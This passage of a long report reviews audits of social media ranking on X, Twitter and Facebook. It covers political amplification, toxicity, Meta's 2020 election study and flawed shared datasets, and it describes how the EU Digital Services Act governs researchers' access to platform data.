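The studies disagree about whether the feed shows people more content from their own political side. Ye and colleagues found that the most amplified liberal commentators got over 50% more exposure in the left-leaning puppets' feeds than in the balanced puppets' feeds, and conservative commentators got a similar increase in the right-leaning puppets' feeds. Morosini and colleagues found that left-leaning personas saw no more left-leaning posts in "For You" than in "Following", while right-leaning personas saw 17% fewer.

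Both teams collected data in November 2024, so a change in the algorithm is unlikely to explain the difference. Their different baselines probably explain much of it. As a made-up example, suppose left-leaning posts make up 20% of a left-leaning account's "Following" feed, 20% of its "For You" feed, and 12% of a balanced account's "For You" feed. Morosini and colleagues would compare the left-leaning account's two feeds and report no amplification. Ye and colleagues would compare the two accounts' "For You" feeds and report 67% amplification. Both would be right, because the first comparison measures what ranking adds to a user's follows, while the second measures how much the ranked feed depends on those follows.

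Ye and colleagues also note that earlier audits found more centrist recommendations, and suggest that X's algorithm may have changed. But their sock puppets followed only political figures and media, which real users rarely do. Both the date and the design differed from the earlier audits, so either could explain the new result.

### Anger and hostility

The evidence on angry posts is more consistent. Milli and colleagues found that posts in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than posts in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 11.6% of ranked posts and 8.5% of chronological ones. People also reported feeling worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked posts.

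Morosini and colleagues found much the same pattern twenty-one months later, after Twitter had become X, using AI-run accounts instead of volunteers. Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in "For You" than in "Following", making up about 5.4% of the feed compared with 3.9%. The 39.2% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 70%. Polarising posts, which set groups against each other in a moral conflict, were 32.3% more common, at about 18.5% of the feed compared with 14.0%.

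Left-leaning personas saw 80% more toxic posts in the ranked feed, while right-leaning personas saw no clear increase, a difference that the average hides. The researchers did not establish why. If the ranking shows left-leaning users more posts by their opponents, and those posts are hostile, the findings about political lean and toxicity may have the same cause.

Milli and colleagues tested one defence a company could offer, that people like these posts, by asking participants whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. Participants slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but for political posts they preferred those in the chronological feed. When the researchers reordered the posts by these answers, anger and hostility fell, mostly because this removed the other side's posts. Asking users what they want could therefore leave them with a more one-sided feed.

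### What the feed does to opinions

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked feed changed their political opinions. Among the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. About 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching people the other way had no detectable effect on their opinions, as in Meta's experiments during the 2020 US election.

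The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after they leave that feed. Participants who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

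If that is right, comparing the chronological feed with the ranked one could understate the total effect of ranking, because years of ranking have already influenced whom people follow. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own study. The explanation is still uncertain, because only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed. Using it requires an active choice, and people who make that choice may react differently for reasons the surveys did not capture.

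The experiments' results on polarisation seem to conflict. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect of either switch on how participants felt about the two parties. Piccardi and colleagues found that feelings towards the opposing party warmed by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale when the extension pushed hostile posts down, and cooled by 2.5 points when it added more.

The strength of the treatment probably explains this. The extension cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91% for a week, whereas choosing one of X's feeds over the other changes the mix of posts much less. Hostile posts could therefore affect people's feelings even if the ranking has no measurable effect of its own. Both changes that Piccardi and colleagues measured were also only narrowly statistically significant.

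### Finding a skew without finding its cause

Li and Gao observe that audits of this kind do not examine the system's internal components. Someone comparing two feeds could not tell whether a lean to the right came from a deliberate boost, the choice of candidate posts, a model that has learned what users react to, or several of these at once.

Morosini and colleagues could test one kind of cause, the information a user gives X. They kept each persona's behaviour the same but changed the age, gender or location that X could see. On average, no change had a statistically significant effect after correction for the number of tests. For particular personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. X's system therefore seems to respond to these details, but in different directions for different people.

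Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts gained more visibility in the ranked feed if they posted content that stirred up conflict, or if Musk had replied to or reposted them. Once the researchers controlled for these and other characteristics, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones. They conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained visibility because of their behavior rather than their politics.

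That conclusion covers only half of the gap, because left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones in the same analysis. The associations also may not be causal, since Musk may have replied to accounts that the ranking had already shown him.

### What the published code added

The published code played a small part in these studies, and neither team needed it to take its measurements. Milli and colleagues cited Twitter's description of its ranking model to show that the model predicted ten kinds of engagement, and Ye and colleagues used the 2023 release to explain how the system finds posts by strangers.

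The code is more useful when compared with users' actual feeds. By default, the 2023 release multiplied paying subscribers' scores, which would lead someone reading only the code to expect a large advantage. But Efstratiou and colleagues, using feeds from the month before that release, found that subscribers gained no more visibility from ranking than unverified accounts did. Someone with only the feeds would not have known to look for a multiplier. The comparison is not conclusive, because the live system may have used other values and the analysis included only accounts that at least three participants followed.

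The labels that tracked Musk's posts are a similar case. In the matched sample, Musk's posts reached 94 of 376 people through the chronological feed and 179 through the ranked one. Milli and colleagues found that no other account gained nearly as much. They collected their data in the same month that the newsletter Platformer reported a special boost for Musk, which he denied. The code showed that Twitter was measuring Musk's reach, and the audit showed that the ranked feed greatly increased it, but neither shows whether the cause was a special boost or a model that predicted people would react to his posts. An auditor would need the production configuration from February 2023 to find out.

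### Old data and uncertain access

None of these studies uses data from after November 2024. X has since rebuilt its ranking system, as the code it released in January 2026 shows. Even the paper by Morosini and colleagues, published in 2026, describes a feed that no longer exists. These audits therefore cannot establish whether X's current feed leans right or favours toxic posts.

These audits are harder to repeat than they should be. Milli and colleagues obtained the chronological feeds through Twitter's API, shortly before the company raised the API's price beyond what most researchers could afford. Gauthier and colleagues needed X to offer users both a chronological and an algorithmic feed, and X could withdraw that option.

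Sock puppets work only if X tolerates them or fails to notice them. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, write that most platforms' terms of service forbid sock puppets, and that some systems may detect them and behave differently. Duskin and colleagues started with 20 accounts but dropped two after Twitter restricted them. To avoid suspension, Morosini and colleagues added human-like pauses, gave each account an internet address that matched its supposed location, and created the accounts gradually. They also consulted a law clinic and relied on a US court decision that, in their reading, lets researchers break terms of service. Even if a court agreed with them, X could still close the accounts.

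Puppets are also unlike most users because their accounts are new. Studies of volunteers avoid this problem, but a representative group is hard to recruit and keep. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Chhabra, De and Duskin, 2026) tested alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit through a browser extension. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. In the study by Milli and colleagues, 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. Extensions run in desktop browsers, so they miss what people see in the phone app.

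### Are the effects enough?

Some researchers argue that the public needs to know what effects a system has. Duskin and colleagues argue that source code is not enough to understand a system's impact, which also depends on the network of users and on current events. Morosini and colleagues add that the patterns auditors look for often emerge from what a system optimises, so no line of code would reveal them. Behavioural tests also do not require auditors to trust the company's account, because they record the output of the system that actually runs.

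This is a strong argument for anyone deciding whether there is a problem, but a weaker one for anyone trying to fix it. If the lean to the right came from a boost for certain accounts, X could delete the boost. If it came from users' reactions to provocative posts, X would have to change what the system rewards, and a regulator's order to remove a boost would achieve nothing.

Published code could help auditors narrow down the cause if they knew when each change took effect. X has updated its code frequently since August 2026, and some updates changed engagement weights. Researchers could keep a set of sock puppet accounts running and check whether their feeds shifted when a published weight changed. They would have to rule out changes in the news and in unpublished parts of the system, but if the feeds shifted after several such updates, that would be evidence of what the weight does and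 that X was using the published value.

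## What did privileged access to platform data teach, and who set its terms?

Researchers who audit a feed without the company's help must sample it through volunteers or artificial accounts. The company has records of what all its users saw, and it can change the feed for as many of them as it likes. Facebook has twice given selected academics privileged access to some of this, and Twitter's own researchers published a study based on an experiment that no outsider could have run.

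### Facebook's dataset of shared links

In April 2018, soon after the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, Facebook agreed to share data with academics who study elections and democracy. The political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily set up Social Science One to run the programme and choose the researchers. Facebook would have no right to approve the researchers' papers.

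*Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, by King and Persily, reports that they expected to prepare the data in about two months. It took twenty, mostly because of negotiations over privacy. Facebook sometimes argued that EU data protection law and its own settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission barred researchers from analysing records of individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but accepted that Facebook, which had paid a $5 billion fine after the scandal, would bear the consequences if they were wrong.

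In 2020 Social Science One released a dataset covering 38 million web links shared on Facebook since January 2017. For each link, the dataset gave the approximate number of people who had viewed, clicked, liked or shared it, broken down by characteristics such as age and country. According to King and Persily, no internet company had given academics data on views before.

### How the noise worked and what it cost

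Facebook protected its users by adding random numbers, or noise, to the counts, a technique called differential privacy. The aim is for the published results to look much the same whether or not they include any one person's data. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, give the standard definition. Most of them were advising Facebook on its data releases. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one user's records, and let M be the process that adds the noise. For every set S of possible results:

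probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) is in S + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. Facebook's version was weaker than this definition because it protected each action, such as one person's like of one link, rather than everything a person had done. But 99% of users had taken few enough actions to get nearly the full protection. For each type of action, these users had an ε of 0.41 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, according to the blog *Ted is writing things*. Since e^0.41 is about 1.5, including all of someone's likes could make a published result at most about 1.5 times as likely, so the data reveal little about that person.

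As an invented example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A link that women over 65 shared 6,000 times might appear with 6,008 shares, a negligible error, but one they shared 6 times might appear with −7. Facebook left the negative counts in the data because setting them to zero would have inflated averages.

Evans and King (2022) warn in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* that ignoring the noise can shrink an estimated effect, exaggerate it or reverse its sign. Suppose the true counts vary between links with a standard deviation of 10, the same as the noise. Half of the variance in the published counts is then random, and a simple regression on those counts will give an estimate half the size of the true effect. Researchers can correct for this by doubling the estimate, but that also doubles its margin of error. To measure a small effect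 as precisely as they could with the original data, they would need about twice as many links.

With millions of links, researchers can often tolerate this loss of statistical power. King and Persily compare it to having a large sample instead of the whole population. But the noise obscures small groups, which King and Persily admit may make some valid questions impossible to study. Dividing clicks by views can also give an absurdly large result if the noise leaves the number of views close to zero. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) therefore calculates worst-case ranges for its ratios.

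Facebook also left out links with fewer than about 100 public shares, and this distorted some results more than the noise did. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) compared the dataset with a representative panel of web users. Fake news made up 2.5% of the panel's clicks on Facebook links but 7% of the clicks in the corrected dataset. People are more likely to share fake news publicly, so more of it passes the threshold.

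### Half of the American users were missing

Allen and colleagues had to use a corrected dataset because the first one contained a large error. Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error in August 2021. He compared the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular content, Feinberg reported in the Independent.

That September, Facebook admitted that it had mistakenly left out of the data all US users whose political leaning it could not detect, roughly half of its users in the country. Researchers had already used the data in numerous studies of misinformation, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). At least 110 researchers had received it, according to press coverage excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Persily,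 who no longer co-chaired Social Science One, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises".

Allen and colleagues reran their analysis and found that the error had raised their estimate of fake news's share of clicks from 7% to 10%. The missing users clicked on less fake news than the others, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which makes deliberate manipulation unlikely. The 100-share threshold, which researchers knew about, had distorted their estimate more than the unnoticed error. The error may have affected studies that compared political groups or described Americans in general differently.

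The researchers could not see Facebook's raw records, so they needed a second source to discover the omission. In Brazil, the electoral court's register served as the second source for checking X's list of candidates. Giglietto's second source, however, came from Facebook itself, which could have stopped publishing it.

### Who controlled the 2020 election study

Facebook's next project with academics let them run experiments as well as analyse data. In the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, 17 academics worked with researchers at the company, now called Meta. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes how the two groups divided the work.

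| Part of the study | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Analysis plan | The lead academics, who registered it publicly before the data were available |
| Analysis code | The academics and Meta's researchers together |
| Changes to people's feeds | Meta, on its own servers |
| Labels such as "conservative", "political" and "uncivil" | Meta's internal classifiers |
| Text of the papers | The lead academics |
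| Publication | Meta could not block any result |

The academics took no money from Meta. The company reportedly spent $20 million to $25 million on the project, according to a summary of Munger, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*

### What the experiments found

The researchers recruited consenting US users before the election, changed their feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and surveyed them before and after the vote. Each of the three main experiments changed one thing.

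The first experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. It involved more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram, according to Columbia Journalism Review. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

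The second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes it as a companion study, also led by Andrew Guess. Participants saw less political news and did not become less polarised. They also knew less about the news, an effect a company would want to consider before removing reshares for everyone.

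Nyhan and colleagues ran the third experiment, with 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Meta lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning.

| Share of what people saw | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources with no clear leaning | 25.6% | 35.9% |
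| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| Posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, and the study was large enough to rule out effects bigger than about 0.12 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people see so little politics on Facebook. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

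Ranking could still affect politics despite these results, because all the participants had already been using Facebook or Instagram, often for years, and the first experiment tested only what happens when ranking stops. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions only when they moved people onto the ranked feed, a change Meta's study could not test.

Outsiders can run some feed experiments without the platform's help, as Piccardi and colleagues did on X with a browser extension. But without Meta, outsiders could not have removed feed ranking for tens of thousands of people for three months, on phones as well as computers.

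The study by Nyhan and colleagues also measured what all US adults on Facebook had seen, about 231 million people a month, using data only Meta could supply. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from the other side. About a fifth got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Researchers could not determine how common such "echo chambers" are as confidently from a panel of volunteers, because people who volunteer differ from those who don't. The participants in the experiment, for example, used Facebook more than most people and saw more like-minded content.

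### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur and published his assessment, "Independence by Permission", in *Science* in 2023. The Tech Policy Press interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* quotes its main conclusions. Wagner judged the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but wrote that the research was independent only because Meta allowed it to be, and that the project "is not a model for future industry academy collaborations".

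Wagner told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had provided virtually all the data the academics requested and had not tried to influence them. That answers the worry that Meta interfered with the results, but Meta still chose which study to allow and can refuse the next one. Academics also can't request data unless they know the company holds them.

Meta used the results to defend itself. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. He also stressed that the academics had been fully independent, which made the results more useful to the company. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that some of the academics disagreed with how Meta presented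 their findings.

Other researchers can check the calculations using de-identified data held in an archive at the University of Michigan. Approved academics can analyse the data inside a secure system, either to validate the findings or to study elections. The consent form that participants signed sets those limits. Nobody can use the archive to repeat an experiment or find out what Meta's ranking system was doing while the experiments ran.

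### The emergency changes

Meta changed that ranking system during the study by introducing 63 emergency measures, which it called "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud around the election. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, although the changes affected the ranked feed they compared with the chronological one.

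Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues used Social Science One's links dataset to see how much the emergency measures had contributed to this difference. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. News from trustworthy sources kept its relative gain until early March 2021.

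On these figures, the emergency measures could account for a large part of the difference. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59.1. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78, without them. That is only 22% lower than the chronological feed's share. If the measures began on election day and so covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the gap without them would have been about 32%.

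Both figures are rough. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets rated poorly for factual reporting, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users whom Facebook had repeatedly flagged. The 24% comes from a comparison over time without a control group, so something other than the ranking may have contributed. Bagchi and colleagues note that election misinformation may have surged in the same period, which could have hidden part of the measures' effect. The public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

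*Science* responded with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). The journal's editor said the paper did not need a correction but that people citing it before the 2024 election should know about the changes, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions at the time. Meta and the academics both said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. Guess and colleagues had written in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results.

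These replies answer the suspicion that Meta rigged the study, for which there is no good evidence. The measures had an obvious purpose unrelated to the study, and Meta applied them to its platform, not just to the participants. But the replies don't make the 40.9% figure a reliable description of Facebook's normal feed. The ranked feed probably did show less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, though by a smaller margin than the paper suggests.

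The result on attitudes still holds, but more narrowly. Guess and colleagues found no difference in attitudes between users of a chronological feed and users of a ranked feed, but for part of the study Meta had temporarily cleaned up the ranked feed with emergency measures. Facebook's normal ranking might have had a different effect. This problem affects the experiment on like-minded sources less, because the emergency measures applied to both of its groups.

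Bagchi and colleagues could check one of Meta's research programmes only because they had the links dataset from another. They had a data-sharing agreement with Meta, but Meta played no part in their study and did not review it. As of September 2024, Facebook had not updated the dataset since 2022, so researchers could not use it to check a current experiment.

### Later reassessments

Researchers were still arguing about the project in late 2025. Krause and colleagues had accused academics in such collaborations of letting companies control how variables were coded. González-Bailón and Lazer, who both took part in the election study, strongly disagreed in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. The critics replied in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers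 makes findings harder to replicate.

In the study by Nyhan and colleagues, the academics decided how to use Meta's labels and checked the political ones against what people said about themselves. But Meta built the classifiers used to label people as conservative and posts as uncivil, so a research team without Meta's help could not apply the same definitions to new data.

Munger considers the project the peak of this kind of social science and still finds it inadequate. One of its experiments paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram before the election. The estimated effect was a 2.6 percentage point drop in support for Trump, which could decide a close election, but it did not pass the project's preregistered test of statistical significance. Even a study that is very large by academic standards can therefore fail to detect effects that matter.

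Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can replicate these experiments because the platforms have changed too much. The Instagram experiment ran before the company moved to a much more heavily ranked feed in 2021, and its results appeared two years after that move. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) published another paper from the project in May 2025, more than four years after the election.

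*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that experiments on individuals may also miss effects on society. Nyhan and colleagues studied about one in every 10,000 US users. If Meta made the same change for everyone, politicians and publishers might post different things, and people's friends would see different feeds too. An experiment that changes so few feeds cannot measure these effects.

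### Twitter's experiment on itself

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on a chronological feed as an experiment. In 2020, when this group still included nearly two million daily users, Twitter's researchers compared it with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* reports how far each feed spread posts by 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries.

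The study measures amplification by the number of people who see at least one of a party's posts:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

If a party reached 10% of chronological users and 25% of ranked users, its amplification would be 150%. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party had higher amplification than the main left-wing one. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives had 167% and the Liberals 43%. In the UK, the Conservatives had 176% and Labour 112%. Far-left and far-right parties generally had less amplification than moderate ones.

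The study found no link between party and amplification for individual politicians. The researchers reconcile this with the main result by pointing out that politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two politicians in each party reach the same 10 people on the chronological feed, and ranking doubles each politician's audience to 20. If both politicians in one party reach the same 20 people, their party's reach goes from 10 to 20. If the other party's two politicians reach two separate groups of 20, its reach goes from 10 to 40. The second party gains more even though every politician gets the same boost. The main result is therefore about how many people a party reaches, and does not show that Twitter gave each right-wing politician an extra boost.

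Twitter's control group was better than any available to outsiders because most of its members had never had a ranked feed. In the study by Milli and colleagues, years of ranking had already influenced whom participants followed. Twitter's control group could still see posts shared by users of the ranked feed, however, so the researchers who used this group think their figures probably understate the effect of ranking.

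Twitter had also used this experiment to improve its ranking, so the system was changing as the researchers measured it. They did not establish why the right gained more, though they mention differences in how parties use Twitter as one possible reason.

Twitter published an unflattering result, which is to its researchers' credit, but outsiders cannot know what other analyses it ran and kept private. They also could not rerun this one, because only Twitter knew which accounts were in the control group and what those accounts had seen. The sock-puppet and volunteer studies of 2022 to 2024 found a similar lean in the United States, and they are the closest outsiders have come to checking Twitter's result.

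### How much research depends on the companies

Privileged access can influence a whole field as well as a single study. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, received funding from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties in 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified one from the article itself in only 20%.

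The ties are concentrated among a few researchers. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any, and the top tenth accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie. Meta was the most common partner, with ties to 14% of authors, while only 1% had ties to X.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. This figure is less certain because most reviewers are anonymous, and the estimate assumes that they resemble the 82 who were named. A tie is also not evidence of bias, since under this definition an academic who once wrote a paper with a Google employee could count as tied when writing about Facebook.

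Bak-Coleman and colleagues' finding about topics matters more for audits. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how platforms' structure affects what spreads. Companies may be steering academics towards users' behaviour and away from the companies' products, or researchers already interested in users' behaviour may be more likely to work with companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove funding causes the difference.

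### When the companies withdrew access

Most researchers never had privileged access and relied instead on the platforms' APIs, which the companies also controlled. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes a "golden age" that began around 2010, when many platforms offered APIs voluntarily. Facebook restricted its API after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and Reddit then imposed similar restrictions.

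Before the change, anyone could collect up to two million recent tweets a month from Twitter for free, and research institutions could search the full archive. The new basic tier cost $200 a month for 15,000 tweets, according to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023). *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) reports that a million tweets a month cost $5,000 and that Twitter threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the datasets they already had.

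The advertising audit tested whether Twitter enforced its own rules on advertisements. Its researchers identified advertisements by an API field that recorded which application had posted a tweet. Twitter removed that field and their free access while they were still collecting data, so nobody can repeat the audit in the same way to see whether enforcement has improved. Researchers who study automated accounts have a similar problem. They can still use old datasets, but these become less useful each year for understanding the platform, which has changed so much since Musk bought it.

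Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used it to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offers a replacement, the Meta Content Library, but only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which leaves out most newsrooms. Outsiders had also used CrowdTangle to check Facebook's other data, as when Allen and colleagues used its share counts to confirm that the 100-share threshold had caused the links dataset to overstate fake news.

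King and Persily had seen the weakness of voluntary access when they released that dataset in 2020. They asked regulators to require companies to share data for research and to protect those that do. The EU has since given vetted researchers a legal right to request some platform data.

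## Does a legal right to data work better?

Facebook and Twitter gave researchers data voluntarily and later withdrew much of it. The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, makes some access compulsory. Researchers have used the law to get public posts from some platforms, but by mid-September 2026 no regulator had approved a request for a company's internal data.

The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, had designated 28 such services by the end of August 2026, including X, Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Their owners must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. They must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data, and they can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide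 annual turnover for a breach (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers three kinds of access.

| Who gets access | What they can get | Who handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators (paragraphs 1 to 3) | Data needed to check compliance, and explanations of how algorithms work | The regulator makes the demand itself |
| Researchers, including those at non-profits (paragraph 12) | Data already visible to the public on the service | The platform |
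| Vetted researchers (paragraph 4) | Non-public data | The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base |

### Public data and the fine on X

Under paragraph 12, a platform must share public data "without undue delay", and in real time where that is technically possible. Researchers, with or without a university post, must be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it.

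Researchers apply to the platform, so the company under study makes the first decision on access. Platforms disagree about which data count as public, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Bruns also reports that some application forms ask for much more than the Act requires. X has rejected about three-quarters of its applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters.

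The data can be poor even when the approval rate is high. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes TikTok's research API as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had both put researchers through burdensome procedures and often left them with partial or unreliable data. Preliminary findings are formal accusations that the companies can contest.

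The Commission went further against X, fining it €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers and partly over its paid checkmark and its archive of advertisements. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the decision states that charging for access unlawfully restricts research, particularly if the platform offers researchers no alternative. X had also turned away researchers outside the EU on data protection grounds, although paragraph 12 requires only that the research concern risks in the EU.

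On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). The deadline is therefore mid-January 2027, more than three years after the Commission opened the case. The fine established that researchers have an enforceable right, but anyone who wanted X's data for a particular election would have had to wait through several elections.

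### How a request for non-public data works

Paragraph 4 covers the records that Facebook and Twitter used to share only with researchers of their choosing. The European Commission set out the procedure in July 2025 in its *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) and opened an online portal for applications on 28 October that year.

1. Application. Researchers name the platform and describe the data they want. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply to the one in their own country, but it only gives an opinion. The coordinator where the platform has its EU base decides, and for most of the large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
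2. Vetting. The deciding coordinator has 80 working days, which it can extend, to check whether the researchers meet seven conditions.
3. Order. If they do, the coordinator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets a deadline and the form of access. Researchers may receive a copy of the data or have to work inside a secure system.
4. Objection. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
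5. Mediation. A platform that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can decline. The two sides have up to 20 working days to start the mediation and 40 to finish it, and if it fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

If everyone used all the time allowed, these steps would take about 33 weeks. Extensions and court cases would add to that.

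On paper this is a clear improvement on Meta's 2020 election study, because a platform does not choose the researchers or their question. It can make them delete data or avoid standard analytical tools only if the coordinator's order says so. Commercial reasons do not automatically entitle it to refuse access, though they may justify stricter security. The coordinator must also publish a summary of every order, including the terms of access.

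The right is still narrow. Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, and their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or a company's measures against them. A newsroom or a campaign group like Sleeping Giants Brasil would not normally qualify. Researchers who want to compare several platforms have to apply separately for each one.

### Does "data" include code or prompts?

Neither the Act nor the delegated regulation defines "data". The regulation gives examples instead:

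- what individual users saw and how they reacted
- information used to personalise recommendations
- results of A/B tests, in which a company tries out versions of a feature on different users
- data on content moderation systems, including logs of changes to them

The list is open-ended. Platforms must also supply whatever researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and descriptions of a system's architecture.

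Stored model outputs are the strongest candidates to count as data. For example, a sample of Grok's labels for posts on X would fit the list well. A prompt that tells Grok how to recognise spam might count as data on a moderation system. But X withheld its prompts to prevent people from gaming its systems, and would probably object on security grounds.

The right to data less clearly covers source code. The examples don't mention it, and only regulators have an explicit right to learn about "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of algorithms. A researcher might get a description of a program's architecture but not the program itself. How much researchers can get will remain unclear until a coordinator has to decide a case.

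Researchers may also have trouble getting outputs that a company would have to generate specially, because the regulation lists "non-existence of the requested data" as a possible justification for an objection. For example, the test of subscriber status that Bekavac and Mayer suggested needs scores that X does not have unless it has run the test itself. Vetted access may therefore give researchers good records of what a system did, but much less help in finding out why.

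In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that companies can exploit the missing definition of "data". The title borrows the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term for a word with no settled meaning that rival groups try to define. Annabell analysed ten submissions on the draft rules from the companies behind 15 of the 25 services designated at the time. Amazon and Booking.com wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving any access to raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data, which would rule out the test of subscriber status.

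Companies also have to publish catalogues of the data they hold. Annabell found that Meta and Google mostly pointed to datasets and APIs that already existed, and that TikTok, Amazon and Temu favoured numerical measures. The retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests and moderation documents. Annabell worries that the companies' narrow reading will become the default and push aside qualitative research, such as the study of internal guidelines. An AI auditor has reason to share this worry, because prompts, like internal guidelines, are written instructions.

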